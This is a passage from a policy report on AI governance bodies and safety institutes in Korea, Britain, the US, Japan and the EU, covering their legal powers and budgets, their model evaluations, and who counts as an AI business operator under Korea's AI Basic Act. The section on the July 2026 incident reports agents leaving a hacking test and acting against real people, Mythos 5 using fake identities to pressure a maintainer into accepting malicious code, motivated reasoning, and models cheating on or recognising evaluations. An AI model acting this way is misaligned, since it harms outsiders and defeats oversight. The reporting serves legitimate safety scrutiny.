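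Italy's two agencies have their own staff, and their real powers over companies make them regulators more than coordination bodies. The law sets up a separate coordination committee in the prime minister's office, made up of the heads of the two agencies and the head of the government's digital department. The prime minister's office also prepares the national AI strategy in agreement with the agencies, and a committee of ministers approves it at least every two years. Italy separates enforcement from strategy more clearly than Korea, whose science ministry has a large part in both.

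### Do these councils have enough authority?

Critics can argue that an AI council adds meetings and paperwork but no authority, because ministries still hold the money, staff and legal powers, and the council can only repeat what they were already willing to do. There is some evidence for this in Korea. The full council went more than eight months without meeting between February and November 2026, and Ha, not the president, led the November meeting. A year after the council's launch, the president's AI secretary was still complaining that barriers between ministries slow down good policies, according to 박. In their comparison of national policies, Prabhakar and colleagues argue that mandates and budgets determine whether a government can carry out its commitments, which also gives the critics some support.

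Defenders can reply that a council doesn't need its own legal powers if its chair can already give orders to ministers. On this view, a council is useful because it brings conflicts to the chair's attention and records who has to do what. At the November meeting, for example, the Korean council set up seven task forces with specific goals. One must find ten additions to the action plan by June 2027 to prepare for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Another has until March to produce a system for diagnosing AI security problems. Deadlines like these make it easier to see when a ministry hasn't done what it was assigned.

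The reply is convincing for disputes inside government, but it holds only while the chair stays interested. Japan's headquarters is in the strongest position because every minister belongs to it and the cabinet decides on its plan. Taiwan's committee is the most open to the criticism, at least until it shows that it will meet more often than the law requires. Korea's council falls between them. It has more staff than Taiwan's committee and works more often below the top level, but it lacks Japan's direct link to cabinet decisions.

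A council can also get credit for work that a ministry was already doing. In November, the Korean council approved a plan to expand data sharing across government through a system that already served 848 public bodies. The interior ministry had been piloting that system since September. The guidance on AI laws will be a better test of the council's influence, because ministries often want new statutes of their own and would have to give them up to follow it.

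## The legal basis and powers of AI safety institutes

Governments set up AI safety institutes to find out whether a new AI model would help someone attack a bank or make a pathogen. A coordination body can settle disputes between ministries, but it can't make that assessment. An institute's legal position depends on four things: whether a statute creates or recognises it, whether it can demand access to a company's models, whether it can give orders or impose penalties, and whether it is independent of the ministry that promotes AI. None of these follows from the others. For example, Korea's institute has a statutory basis but no power over companies, while the EU's AI Office has strong powers but belongs to a department that also promotes the AI industry.

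An AI safety institute can test a model that is already on sale, as any customer can, within the company's terms of use. But it usually has to ask the company for access to a model before release, or to a version with the safeguards switched off. Testing without safeguards gives a better idea of what the model could do if someone got around them.

| Body | Basis in statute? | Can demand access? | Can order or punish? | Independent of AI promotion? |
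|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea AI Safety Institute | Yes, Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | No | No | No: the science minister operates it |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | No | No: part of the technology department |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Only the general powers of its parent agency | No | No | No: part of the Commerce Department |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Only the general powers of its parent agency | No | No | No: its parent answers to the economy ministry |
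| EU AI Office | Yes, the AI Act | Yes | Yes, on the Commission's behalf | No: part of the Commission's digital department |

### Article 12 of the Korean Act

Article 12 allows the science minister to operate an AI safety institute but does not require it, although Lee describes the Act as calling for one. The minister could therefore close the institute without breaking the Act. The article also allows the government to fund the institute but does not set an amount.

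The institute's listed tasks are mostly research. It defines and analyses safety risks, and studies safety policy, evaluation methods, safety technology and standards. It also cooperates with foreign bodies and helps with the safety duties that Article 32 places on developers of the largest models. The enforcement decree can add tasks.

Neither the Act nor the decree appears to give the institute any power over companies. In the Ministry of Science and ICT's summary of the draft decree, the provisions on the institute cover its designation and operation. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the ministry would finalise the decree largely as drafted. The minister holds the powers to investigate and fine. Article 39 covers delegating authority and entrusting tasks to other bodies, so the ministry may be able to hand some technical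 work to the institute without giving it powers of its own.

The institute's founding director, Kim Myung-joo, wanted to keep it out of regulation. At the opening on 27 November 2024, he told reporters that the institute was "not a regulatory agency", according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. He also hoped that the National Assembly would pass the AI Basic Act.

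Because the institute can't demand access, it relies on agreements. *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU* (박, 2026) reports that the institute signed one with OpenAI on 17 June 2026. It covers the safety of the most advanced AI and of AI in high-risk fields, and extends an agreement that OpenAI and the science ministry made the previous October. Such a memorandum helps while both sides want to cooperate, but it gives the institute little power over a company that has something to hide.

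### A small unit inside a research institute

The Korean institute is a branch of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded research body. ETRI's *Organization* page lists it beside laboratories for AI computing and "creative" AI research. The institute therefore belongs to the same organization as teams that build AI, and it might one day have to evaluate some of their work. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* notes that the science minister is responsible for operating the institute. The ministry's conflict between promoting and policing AI therefore extends to the institute.

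According to the Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* page, the institute has three main sections: policy and international work, evaluation, and basic research. Its *AI Safety Policy* page says it also offers companies safety consulting. Consulting is easier for a body that can't fine its clients, but helping to improve a product could make the institute reluctant to criticise it.

Its evaluation team had only seven people in September 2026, six who tested models and one who worked on law and norms, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*. The six testers check whether a model can assist hacking or gives out dangerous biological information, and whether users can get around its safeguards. Most of the comparative figures below come from the office of Lee Jeong-heon, a ruling-party member of the National Assembly.

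| Country | Staff | Planned staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 technical evaluators | | 8.9 billion won ($5.9 million) |
| United States | 34 | 80 | 23.2 billion won ($15 million) |
| Japan | 31 | 60 in 2026, about 200 in the long run | Over 80 billion won ($53 million) |
| Britain | About 200, of whom over 100 are technical | | 121.6 billion won ($80 million) |

The staff figures aren't quite comparable, because the Korean figure counts only people who test models, while the British figure counts all staff. Even so, Britain has well over ten times as many technical staff as Korea has evaluators, and its institute's budget is almost 14 times as large.

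Computing power is another constraint. The Korean institute has five servers with graphics processors, two of them rented from a private cloud company. Lee Jeong-heon's office argues that this is too little to properly test the largest models, or models that run without safeguards. The British institute has priority access to national computing resources worth £1.5 billion.

### Proposals to strengthen the Korean institute

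Lee Jeong-heon wants to amend the AI Basic Act to make the institute legally independent, with its own budget and control over hiring. He argues that being under ETRI makes it hard for the institute to recruit specialists and evaluate models independently. His proposal addresses the institute's most obvious weaknesses, but a separate body would need its own administration, and a unit with six evaluators may gain more from ETRI's support services than it loses in freedom. Independence would help more if the institute also grew.

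ITIF proposes a different amendment, under which Article 12 would authorise the institute to test AI systems already in use in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and incidents, and publish its findings. It argues that the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to its risk, so oversight should depend on how systems perform in practice. The institute already evaluates models, but a clear mandate to publish would make it harder for a ministry to suppress an embarrassing result. The institute would still depend on companies to volunteer information about incidents unless the amendment also required them to supply it.

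A third proposal would increase the state's powers without necessarily changing the institute. On 3 August 2026 Kim Seong-won, an opposition member, and his co-sponsors introduced a bill that would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) lists it among nine bills to amend the Act introduced in about six weeks. The state would have to decide which models were dangerous enough to designate, and the institute is the obvious candidate to test them. Testing would bring the institute closer to regulation even if the ministry made the final decision.

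In October 2026 the institute was building a national system for evaluating AI safety, according to 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*. Funding for such work is growing, but more slowly than other AI spending. 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, reported that the science ministry's draft 2027 budget includes 27.4 billion won for AI safety and trust, up 36%, and 6.1 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure, up 116%. The safety figure also covers work on deepfakes and ethics, so the institute can expect only part of it.

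The ratio between the two figures, which critics emphasize, is 224 to 1. This ratio alone is not very informative, since buying processors costs far more than testing a model, and one server project accounts for 3.85 trillion won. The ratio was 36 to 1 in 2024, and the increase is more worrying because it means spending on safety has fallen well behind the industry it is supposed to keep up with.

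### Britain's institute

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the British AI industry. No statute gives it tasks or powers. It tests unreleased models because companies agree to let it, and it can't stop a release or fine anyone.

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he planned to make companies' voluntary testing commitments legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but don't run day to day. In February 2025, without needing Parliament's approval, he changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security" and announced that it would focus on serious threats such as cyberattacks and weapons and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. By November 2025 the government still hadn't introduced a bill to carry out his earlier plans.

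The institute has done good technical work despite its weak legal position. Kim Myung-joo told 김 that Britain leads the world in evaluating AI and that Korea is trying to catch up.

### The US center and the voluntary access framework

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency within the Commerce Department. The center relies on the general authority Congress has given NIST to work on AI standards and measurement. In August 2024, under its earlier name, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release.

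The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024 would have written the US AI Safety Institute into law. A House bill from the same year, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, would have created a similar center at NIST under a new name. Both bills got through committee with bipartisan support, but neither became law.

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so a company can refuse in theory, but it has to consider what else the government might do. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it didn't allow them back until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About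 the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

That description is persuasive when applied to the largest companies. The center can't punish a company for refusing access, but it belongs to a department that has shown it can take a model off the market. Outsiders can't easily check how the framework operates, because in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, The Information, November 2026).

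These events also matter to countries that depend on American models. In August, Ha Jung-woo, the vice chair of Korea's presidential council, cited the export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and warned that such controls could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). An agreement between the Korean institute and an American company is useful only if the US government lets the company honor it.

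### Japan's institute

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. The Cabinet Office and other ministries also help run the institute. The agency has its own statute, but the AI Promotion Act left out the institute and so did not change its legal position.

The government has strengthened the institute in other ways. It used a supplementary budget to raise its funding to the level in the table and plans to almost double its staff in 2026. The institute still works through guidance and cooperation, like most of Japan's AI policy.

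### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office tests and studies advanced models, as a safety institute does, but it is also a regulator. The European Commission set it up by a decision in January 2024, before the EU AI Act became law. The Act then recognised the office and gave the Commission powers over general-purpose models. The office exercises these powers on the Commission's behalf.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can require a company to hand over documents and information about a model. If these aren't enough to judge whether the company is complying, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself and to demand access, including to the source code. It can also use this power to investigate serious risks that affect the whole EU market. Article 93 lets it require a company to fix a problem, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. A company that refuses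 access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The office is therefore a borderline case of a safety institute. It is no more independent of AI promotion than the others, since the same Commission department supports European AI companies and research. This potential conflict of interest is similar to the Korean institute's, though the office has much greater powers.

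### The case for a statute

Supporters of a statute argue that it makes an institute more permanent, since a minister can't repeal a statute alone. This could also help the institute recruit skilled evaluators, who can usually earn more at an AI company and may not want to join a body that could disappear after an election.

The figures give little support to a second argument, that a statute protects an institute's budget. Korea's institute is the only one of the four non-regulators with its own article in a national AI law, but it has the smallest budget, while Britain's has the largest without any statute. Four countries are too few to settle the question, and Korea might have spent even less without Article 12, but permission to fund an institute doesn't ensure that a government will fund it well.

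Access is a stronger argument for a statute, provided that the statute grants it. Leading companies agreed in 2023 to let governments test their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had not yet given the British institute this access. Cooperation then improved without a law, and by the end of the year the British and American institutes had tested new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before release. But a company that cooperates voluntarily can still decide what to show and for how long, and the most careless developers are probably the least likely to volunteer.

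### The case against

Legislation is slow. More than four years passed between the first Korean AI bill and the Act, and the Korean institute opened before the Assembly passed it. A statutory list of tasks can also go out of date as AI changes. Article 12 partly avoids this by letting the decree add tasks, a sensible model for other countries.

Opponents also worry that companies would stop trusting an institute with legal powers. Testing works best when engineers talk openly about a model's weaknesses, and they may say less if the institute could later fine their employer. This is a reasonable objection to letting an institute punish companies, but not to establishing it by statute. In October 2024 more than 60 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged Congress to put the American institute into law. The bills they supported would have kept its work with companies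 voluntary.

People may also mistake an institute for a regulator. A company might treat a good test result as official approval, or advice as an order. Korea already has some of this problem, because its institute helped draft the guidelines on duties that the ministry enforces.

A legislature could reduce these risks by giving a regulator the power to demand access and impose penalties, while the institute runs the tests and reports the results. Korea's Act comes fairly close to this arrangement, except that the ministry and the institute answer to the same minister. Lee Jeong-heon's proposal would therefore be a useful correction, as long as the minister also had a duty to get the institute the access it needs.

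### The American change of name in 2025

The US center is the best available example of what happens to an institute without a statute when the government changes. On 3 June 2025, after President Trump had revoked the previous administration's order on AI safety, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute and gave it a new mission, though many people had expected it to close. It became the AI industry's main government contact for testing and took on the job of opposing foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome.

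This is good evidence for the argument about permanence, because one official could change the institute's purpose without a vote. A statute with a fixed list of tasks would have made that harder, but it might not have kept the word "safety" in the name, since the 2024 House bill had already dropped it.

The change was also smaller than the name suggests. The center stayed at NIST and kept its focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. In July 2026 it tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, for its ability to assist cyberattacks, its biological risks and the strength of its safeguards, according to 김. Much of the technical work survived without a statute, probably because the new administration wanted it for its own reasons. Work the administration didn't value, such as research on discrimination by AI systems, had neither a statute nor the administration's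 support to protect it.

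## What AI safety institutes have done so far

Most AI safety institutes can't give companies orders, so their influence depends on their test results and who acts on them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published detailed tests of the leading American models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published several assessments of Chinese models, while the Korean and Japanese institutes have put much of their effort into guidance.

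### The steps of an evaluation

To evaluate a model, an institute first needs access to it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numerical values that make it work. For closed models, institutes rely on agreements with developers. The British government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all include a commitment to work with its institute, according to AISI.

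The institute then chooses a risk and builds a test for it. In 2026 AISI has studied cyberattacks, biological tools, flattery of users and models that act against their users' intentions. The simplest kind of test is a set of questions with known answers. For hacking, AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that an AI agent has to break into by working alone over many steps.

Before running the test, the institute decides whether to switch off the developer's safeguards or leave them on to see what an ordinary user could get from the model. AISI has found that models do better when testers let them use more computing power, so a low score may only mean that the testers stopped too early.

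A high score can also be misleading. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so testers have to read the record of a run before counting it as a success. The institute then shares the results with the developer and decides what to publish, within the terms of their agreement.

### British tests of hacking ability

In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, but the network was small and weakly defended, and the model began with access to it.

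Within eight months, models had beaten much harder networks. AISI published the table's May results, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported the December ones.

| Reported | Network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
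| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a test network, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Zero Energy had stronger security than earlier networks and, unlike them, no weak path planted for models to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, both well under half the figures for GPT-6 Astra.

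Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three reasons for caution: the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of a security team is probably the most important, because a team would have time to notice a 15-hour attack. The test is still good evidence that careful network design alone no longer keeps out the best models.

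The result doesn't appear to have changed the model's release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched it about a week later, and AISI published its findings on 1 December. OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for hacking ability at launch, and the British result supported that rating.

The clearest effect was on advice to other organisations. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that AI progress had changed the risks for everyone. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency told IT teams to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours. This advice does not create any new rules for companies.

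### The July incident

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents left the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

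In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The actions began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed them on 28 July through its general monitoring. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour. Its test design was partly to blame. Errors in some instructions made the task look unsolvable to agents within its limits, and nobody had told them not to deceive outsiders. But agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed.

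AISI and Anthropic each published a further investigation in October, both on alignment, which AISI (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so the investigators needed to know whether the attack was an honest mistake.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation, starting just before the attack. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. A further instruction not to attack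 stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

A simple mistake therefore doesn't fully explain the model's behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", because its clearly invalid arguments always supported the conclusion that let it continue. They can't say with confidence how training might have caused this, since they lack information about Anthropic's training process.

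They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
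| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

These figures show that the problem isn't confined to one model or company, but they are a poor ranking of how safe the models are. Anthropic's newer models attacked less, but they also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. The newer models may be better behaved or just better at recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fake. It might act differently on the real internet.

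The incident changed AISI's own practices more clearly than anyone else's. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI no longer gives agents open internet access by default in its hacking tests. AISI also said it was introducing live monitoring and checks that agents can solve each task as intended. It is sharing the records with METR, a non-profit evaluator, for an independent review. This is sensible because an institute that runs dangerous tests needs outside scrutiny as much as a company does.

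### American assessments of Chinese models

The US center's published work in 2026 has mostly been about Chinese open-weight models, which it can test without the developer's help. In April it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the best American models, according to dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. DeepSeek V4 Pro was still the most capable Chinese model the center had assessed.

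The gap is smaller for hacking than for overall ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, was similar in overall ability to an American model released six months earlier, but its hacking ability matched that of one released only four months earlier. Findings on GLM-5.2's safeguards were mixed. AISI also found a narrower gap in hacking than it had measured in 2025. This matters because a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards.

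The British and American institutes tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, together in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that Moonshot AI, the developer, had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking. Such a test is most useful before the weights become public, because the developer can still change its plans, but neither institute could have made Moonshot wait.

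Some of CAISI's work is as much about competition as safety. Its evaluation of an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, measured how often people downloaded the model and how heavily it censored answers in Chinese. When the center published an evaluation of DeepSeek models in 2025, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that it showed "American AI dominates". The center belongs to Lutnick's department and so has an interest in the comparison, though its measurements may well be accurate.

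These assessments could affect what the government buys. NIST lists an agreement under which the center will help the General Services Administration, the main federal purchasing agency, evaluate AI before buying it. The center's work has also led to changes in a commercial product. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that it had fixed, within one business day, security flaws the center found in ChatGPT Agent. Such repairs are probably the most direct benefit of cooperation with developers, though the public usually has to rely on the company's account of them.

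### Work by the Korean and Japanese institutes

Japan's institute published two guides in September 2024. One sets out what to check in an AI system, including harmful output, privacy and robustness. The other explains red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The guides help companies design their own tests, but companies don't have to follow the guides or publish their test results, so it is hard to know how much effect the guides have had.

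The Korean institute has come closer to shaping rules, because it helped draft the guidelines under the AI Basic Act. In December 2025 the science ministry announced that the institute and a Korean standards association had also evaluated a language model from the Korean internet company Kakao. The ministry said the model was safer than models of similar size from Meta and Mistral. This was a useful first step, but the ministry also promotes Korean AI, so an unfavourable result would be better evidence of the institute's independence.

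### The international network

Governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, with Britain, the United States, South Korea and Japan among the members. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The network's new name better describes its purpose, which is to develop shared methods for testing advanced AI.

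In July 2025 members published a joint test of AI agents, which AISI describes as an exercise in improving methods. The Korean and Japanese institutes took part in the test, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. Joint testing can reveal problems that one institute would miss, such as a scoring rule that two teams read differently or a safeguard that works in English but not in Korean. It also gives small institutes access to methods they lack the resources to develop alone.

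The network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue its work on good practice. It doesn't approve or block models, and its methods affect companies only if a government or developer adopts them. Its work could matter for regulation later, because a law that requires companies to test their models needs reliable testing methods. The Kimi K3 evaluation suggests that an agreement between two governments may produce results on a particular model faster.

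### Who sets the terms of voluntary access?

Critics of voluntary access argue that it lets companies decide which models an institute sees, for how long and with what information. The British work partly supports this. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days, and the public saw the results only after the launch. Its December report on Zero Energy covered only OpenAI's models, although the institute expects to test other companies' models later. In its October investigation, AISI could not determine the cause of Mythos 5's behaviour because it lacked information about the model's training.

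A company may behave well to keep an institute's goodwill, but an institute that depends on a company's goodwill may also go easy on the company. An evaluator who expects to ask for access again next month has a reason to soften criticism. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because they can't see what an institute chose not to publish.

Defenders of voluntary access reply that it has produced findings that no law yet compels. AISI has tested unreleased models, switched off safeguards and read models' full reasoning, which ordinary customers cannot do. After the July incident, Anthropic and AISI agreed on terms that let a few researchers at each organisation study unredacted records. No safety institute outside the EU could have demanded any of this.

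AISI has also published results that its partners can't have welcomed. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI still gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. This is some of the better evidence that a voluntary arrangement can survive criticism, at least when the company values the institute's expertise.

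The research is good, as the defenders say, but the critics are right that it is limited. Voluntary access works well for learning what a cooperative company's model can do. With only voluntary access, however, an institute cannot test a closed model if the company refuses, insist on training records, or delay a launch until the institute finishes its work. A legal right to access would be most useful in those cases, although it would achieve little without testers who know how to use it.

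## Which businesses the duties fall on

AI safety institutes mostly depend on companies' cooperation, but South Korea's AI Basic Act places duties directly on businesses. It binds only those that count as "AI business operators". That status depends more on whether a company provides AI to someone else than on how much AI it uses.

### The five definitions

Sun Gyoo Kang (2025) translates the definitions in Article 2 of the Act into English in *South Korea's AI Framework Act and Its Obligations for Businesses*.

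| Term | Meaning | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| AI business operator | A company, person or public body in the AI industry that is a developer or a deployer | Only operators owe the Act's duties |
| Developer | Develops AI and provides it | Checks whether the AI is high-impact; owes the safety duties for the largest models |
| Deployer | Provides an AI product or service using a developer's AI | Tells users about the AI and labels its output; should try to assess effects on basic rights |
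| User | Receives an AI product or service | Owes no duties; gets notice and protection |
| Affected person | Someone whose life, safety or basic rights the AI significantly affects | Owes no duties; gets much less protection than a user |

The Act itself draws few distinctions between the duties of developers and deployers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* noted before the decree appeared. The division in the table comes largely from the ministry's later rules and guidelines, and the two groups still share most of the duties on high-impact AI. Shin & Kim give Naver and OpenAI as examples of developers, and Wrtn, a Korean company whose writing service runs on AI models, as a likely deployer.

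The English terms are misleading. An EU "provider" is roughly what Korea calls a developer. A "deployer" in the EU is an organisation that uses AI in its own work, but in Korea it is one that offers AI to others. An employer that uses a purchased hiring tool is therefore a deployer in the EU but only a user in Korea.

In that example, the tool's seller has to notify and protect the employer, while the applicant is only an affected person. Under the Act, affected persons should get a clear explanation of the main criteria behind an AI's decision. But Sangchul Park says the only regulatory provision that protects them is the impact assessment, which operators only have to "endeavor" to carry out. He objects that an employer or a hospital can protect itself through its contract with the seller, but an applicant or a patient has no such contract. The ministry's guidelines recommend considering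 affected persons when the AI doesn't directly affect the user, but Park finds no clear basis for this in the Act.

### A shop's chatbot and an office assistant

A shop that runs its customer chatbot on a language model bought from another company is a deployer. The lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) uses almost exactly this example in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*. Although the shop didn't train the model, it has to tell customers in advance that they are dealing with an AI and label the chatbot's output, with some exceptions, such as when the use of AI is already obvious. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reports that these duties fall on the business that provides the AI service directly, which here is the shop.

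A firm whose staff use a purchased AI tool to summarise documents is normally just a user. Lee Geun-woo (2026), in *우리 회사는 AI를 '쓰는' 쪽 or '제공하는' 쪽*, compares such a firm to a bakery, which sells bread, not ovens. The firm must still comply with personal data, copyright and trade secret laws, including when employees use AI tools without its knowledge.

A company's status can differ from one service to the next. Lee Geun-woo describes a company that is a user of its translation tool, a deployer of its customer chatbot and possibly the developer of a screening model it trained itself. He advises companies to check their status for each service, and again whenever they change its functions or purpose.

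### A company that modifies someone else's model

ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that "developing" AI includes significantly modifying it. Under the ministry's guideline, a company that only improves a supplied model's performance remains a deployer, but one that significantly changes the model's functions becomes a developer. Relevant factors are whether the original developer could have foreseen the change and whether the system's purpose or structure is now different.

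Lee Geun-woo thinks a company probably doesn't become a developer by adding instructions and a search of company documents to a general model. It probably does if it trains the model further on its own data so that the model can judge loan applications. A company that hires a contractor may still be a developer if it specifies the functions and effectively controls the design.

The distinction matters most for high-impact AI. Article 27 of the decree lets a deployer rely on the developer's plans for managing risk, explaining results and protecting users, unless there has been a major change of function. Even without such a change, the deployer must arrange its own human oversight, keep its own records and be able to show that the developer did its part. It can ask the developer for documents, but the developer only has to try to cooperate. Lee therefore advises deployers to secure access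 to the documents by contract.

CCIA (2025), a trade group for technology companies, argued that whoever controls the final application is best placed to manage its risks, and that original developers shouldn't be responsible for changes they didn't intend. The guideline is partly in line with this, since whoever makes the changes counts as a developer. Sangchul Park objects that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify how duties pass from the original developer to the modifier. This is a particular problem for open-weight models. Under the guidelines, developers should give deployers information and training, but open-weight developers may not know who is using their models.

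### A bank that builds its own loan model

Korean financial firms have begun to extend AI from customer service and product recommendations to loan screening, according to Edaily's *AI가 내 주담대 심사한다면…어디까지 맡겨도 될까* (2026). Suppose a bank builds its own model to judge loan applications and offers customers only the loan. The Act might seem to clearly cover the bank, because someone could lose a home through an error.

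On 16 November 2026, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the Korean firm Bae, Kim & Lee, told a seminar in Seoul that the Act's wording leaves room for such a bank to claim it is neither a developer nor a deployer. ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (2026) reports his argument, which depends on the word "provide". A developer must both develop and provide AI. The bank developed the model, but it can say that it provides loans, not AI. It can say the same about the definition of a deployer, who must provide an AI product or service. It could add that it isn't using "a developer's AI", because no developer supplied the model.

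If the bank is right, it owes none of the operator duties. Newspim's *AI 개발해 내부서만 쓰면 규제 제외?* (2026) reports the same concern about the duties on high-impact AI. By the same argument, an applicant who receives a loan but no AI service isn't a user. The Act requires notice only to users, so applicants might never learn from the bank that AI had judged them. Kang pointed out that people need to know this before they can contest a decision or seek redress.

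Oddly, the bank would face fewer rules for building a model than for buying one. If it bought a screening tool, the bank would be a user and the seller would owe duties on risk management, explanation and record-keeping, but no business would owe those duties if the bank built the tool itself.

Kang called this reading out of step with reality and asked for a clearer definition to rule it out, but he didn't say that the bank is exempt. There are good arguments that the duties cover it. The Act's list of high-impact fields includes "employment and loan assessments", in CSET's translation, and lenders are normally the ones who assess loans. The duties also cover services that use high-impact AI, and a loan that AI helps to decide can fairly be described as one. In a column published on the day of the seminar, Lee Geun-woo wrote that a company may be the developer of a screening model it trained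 itself.

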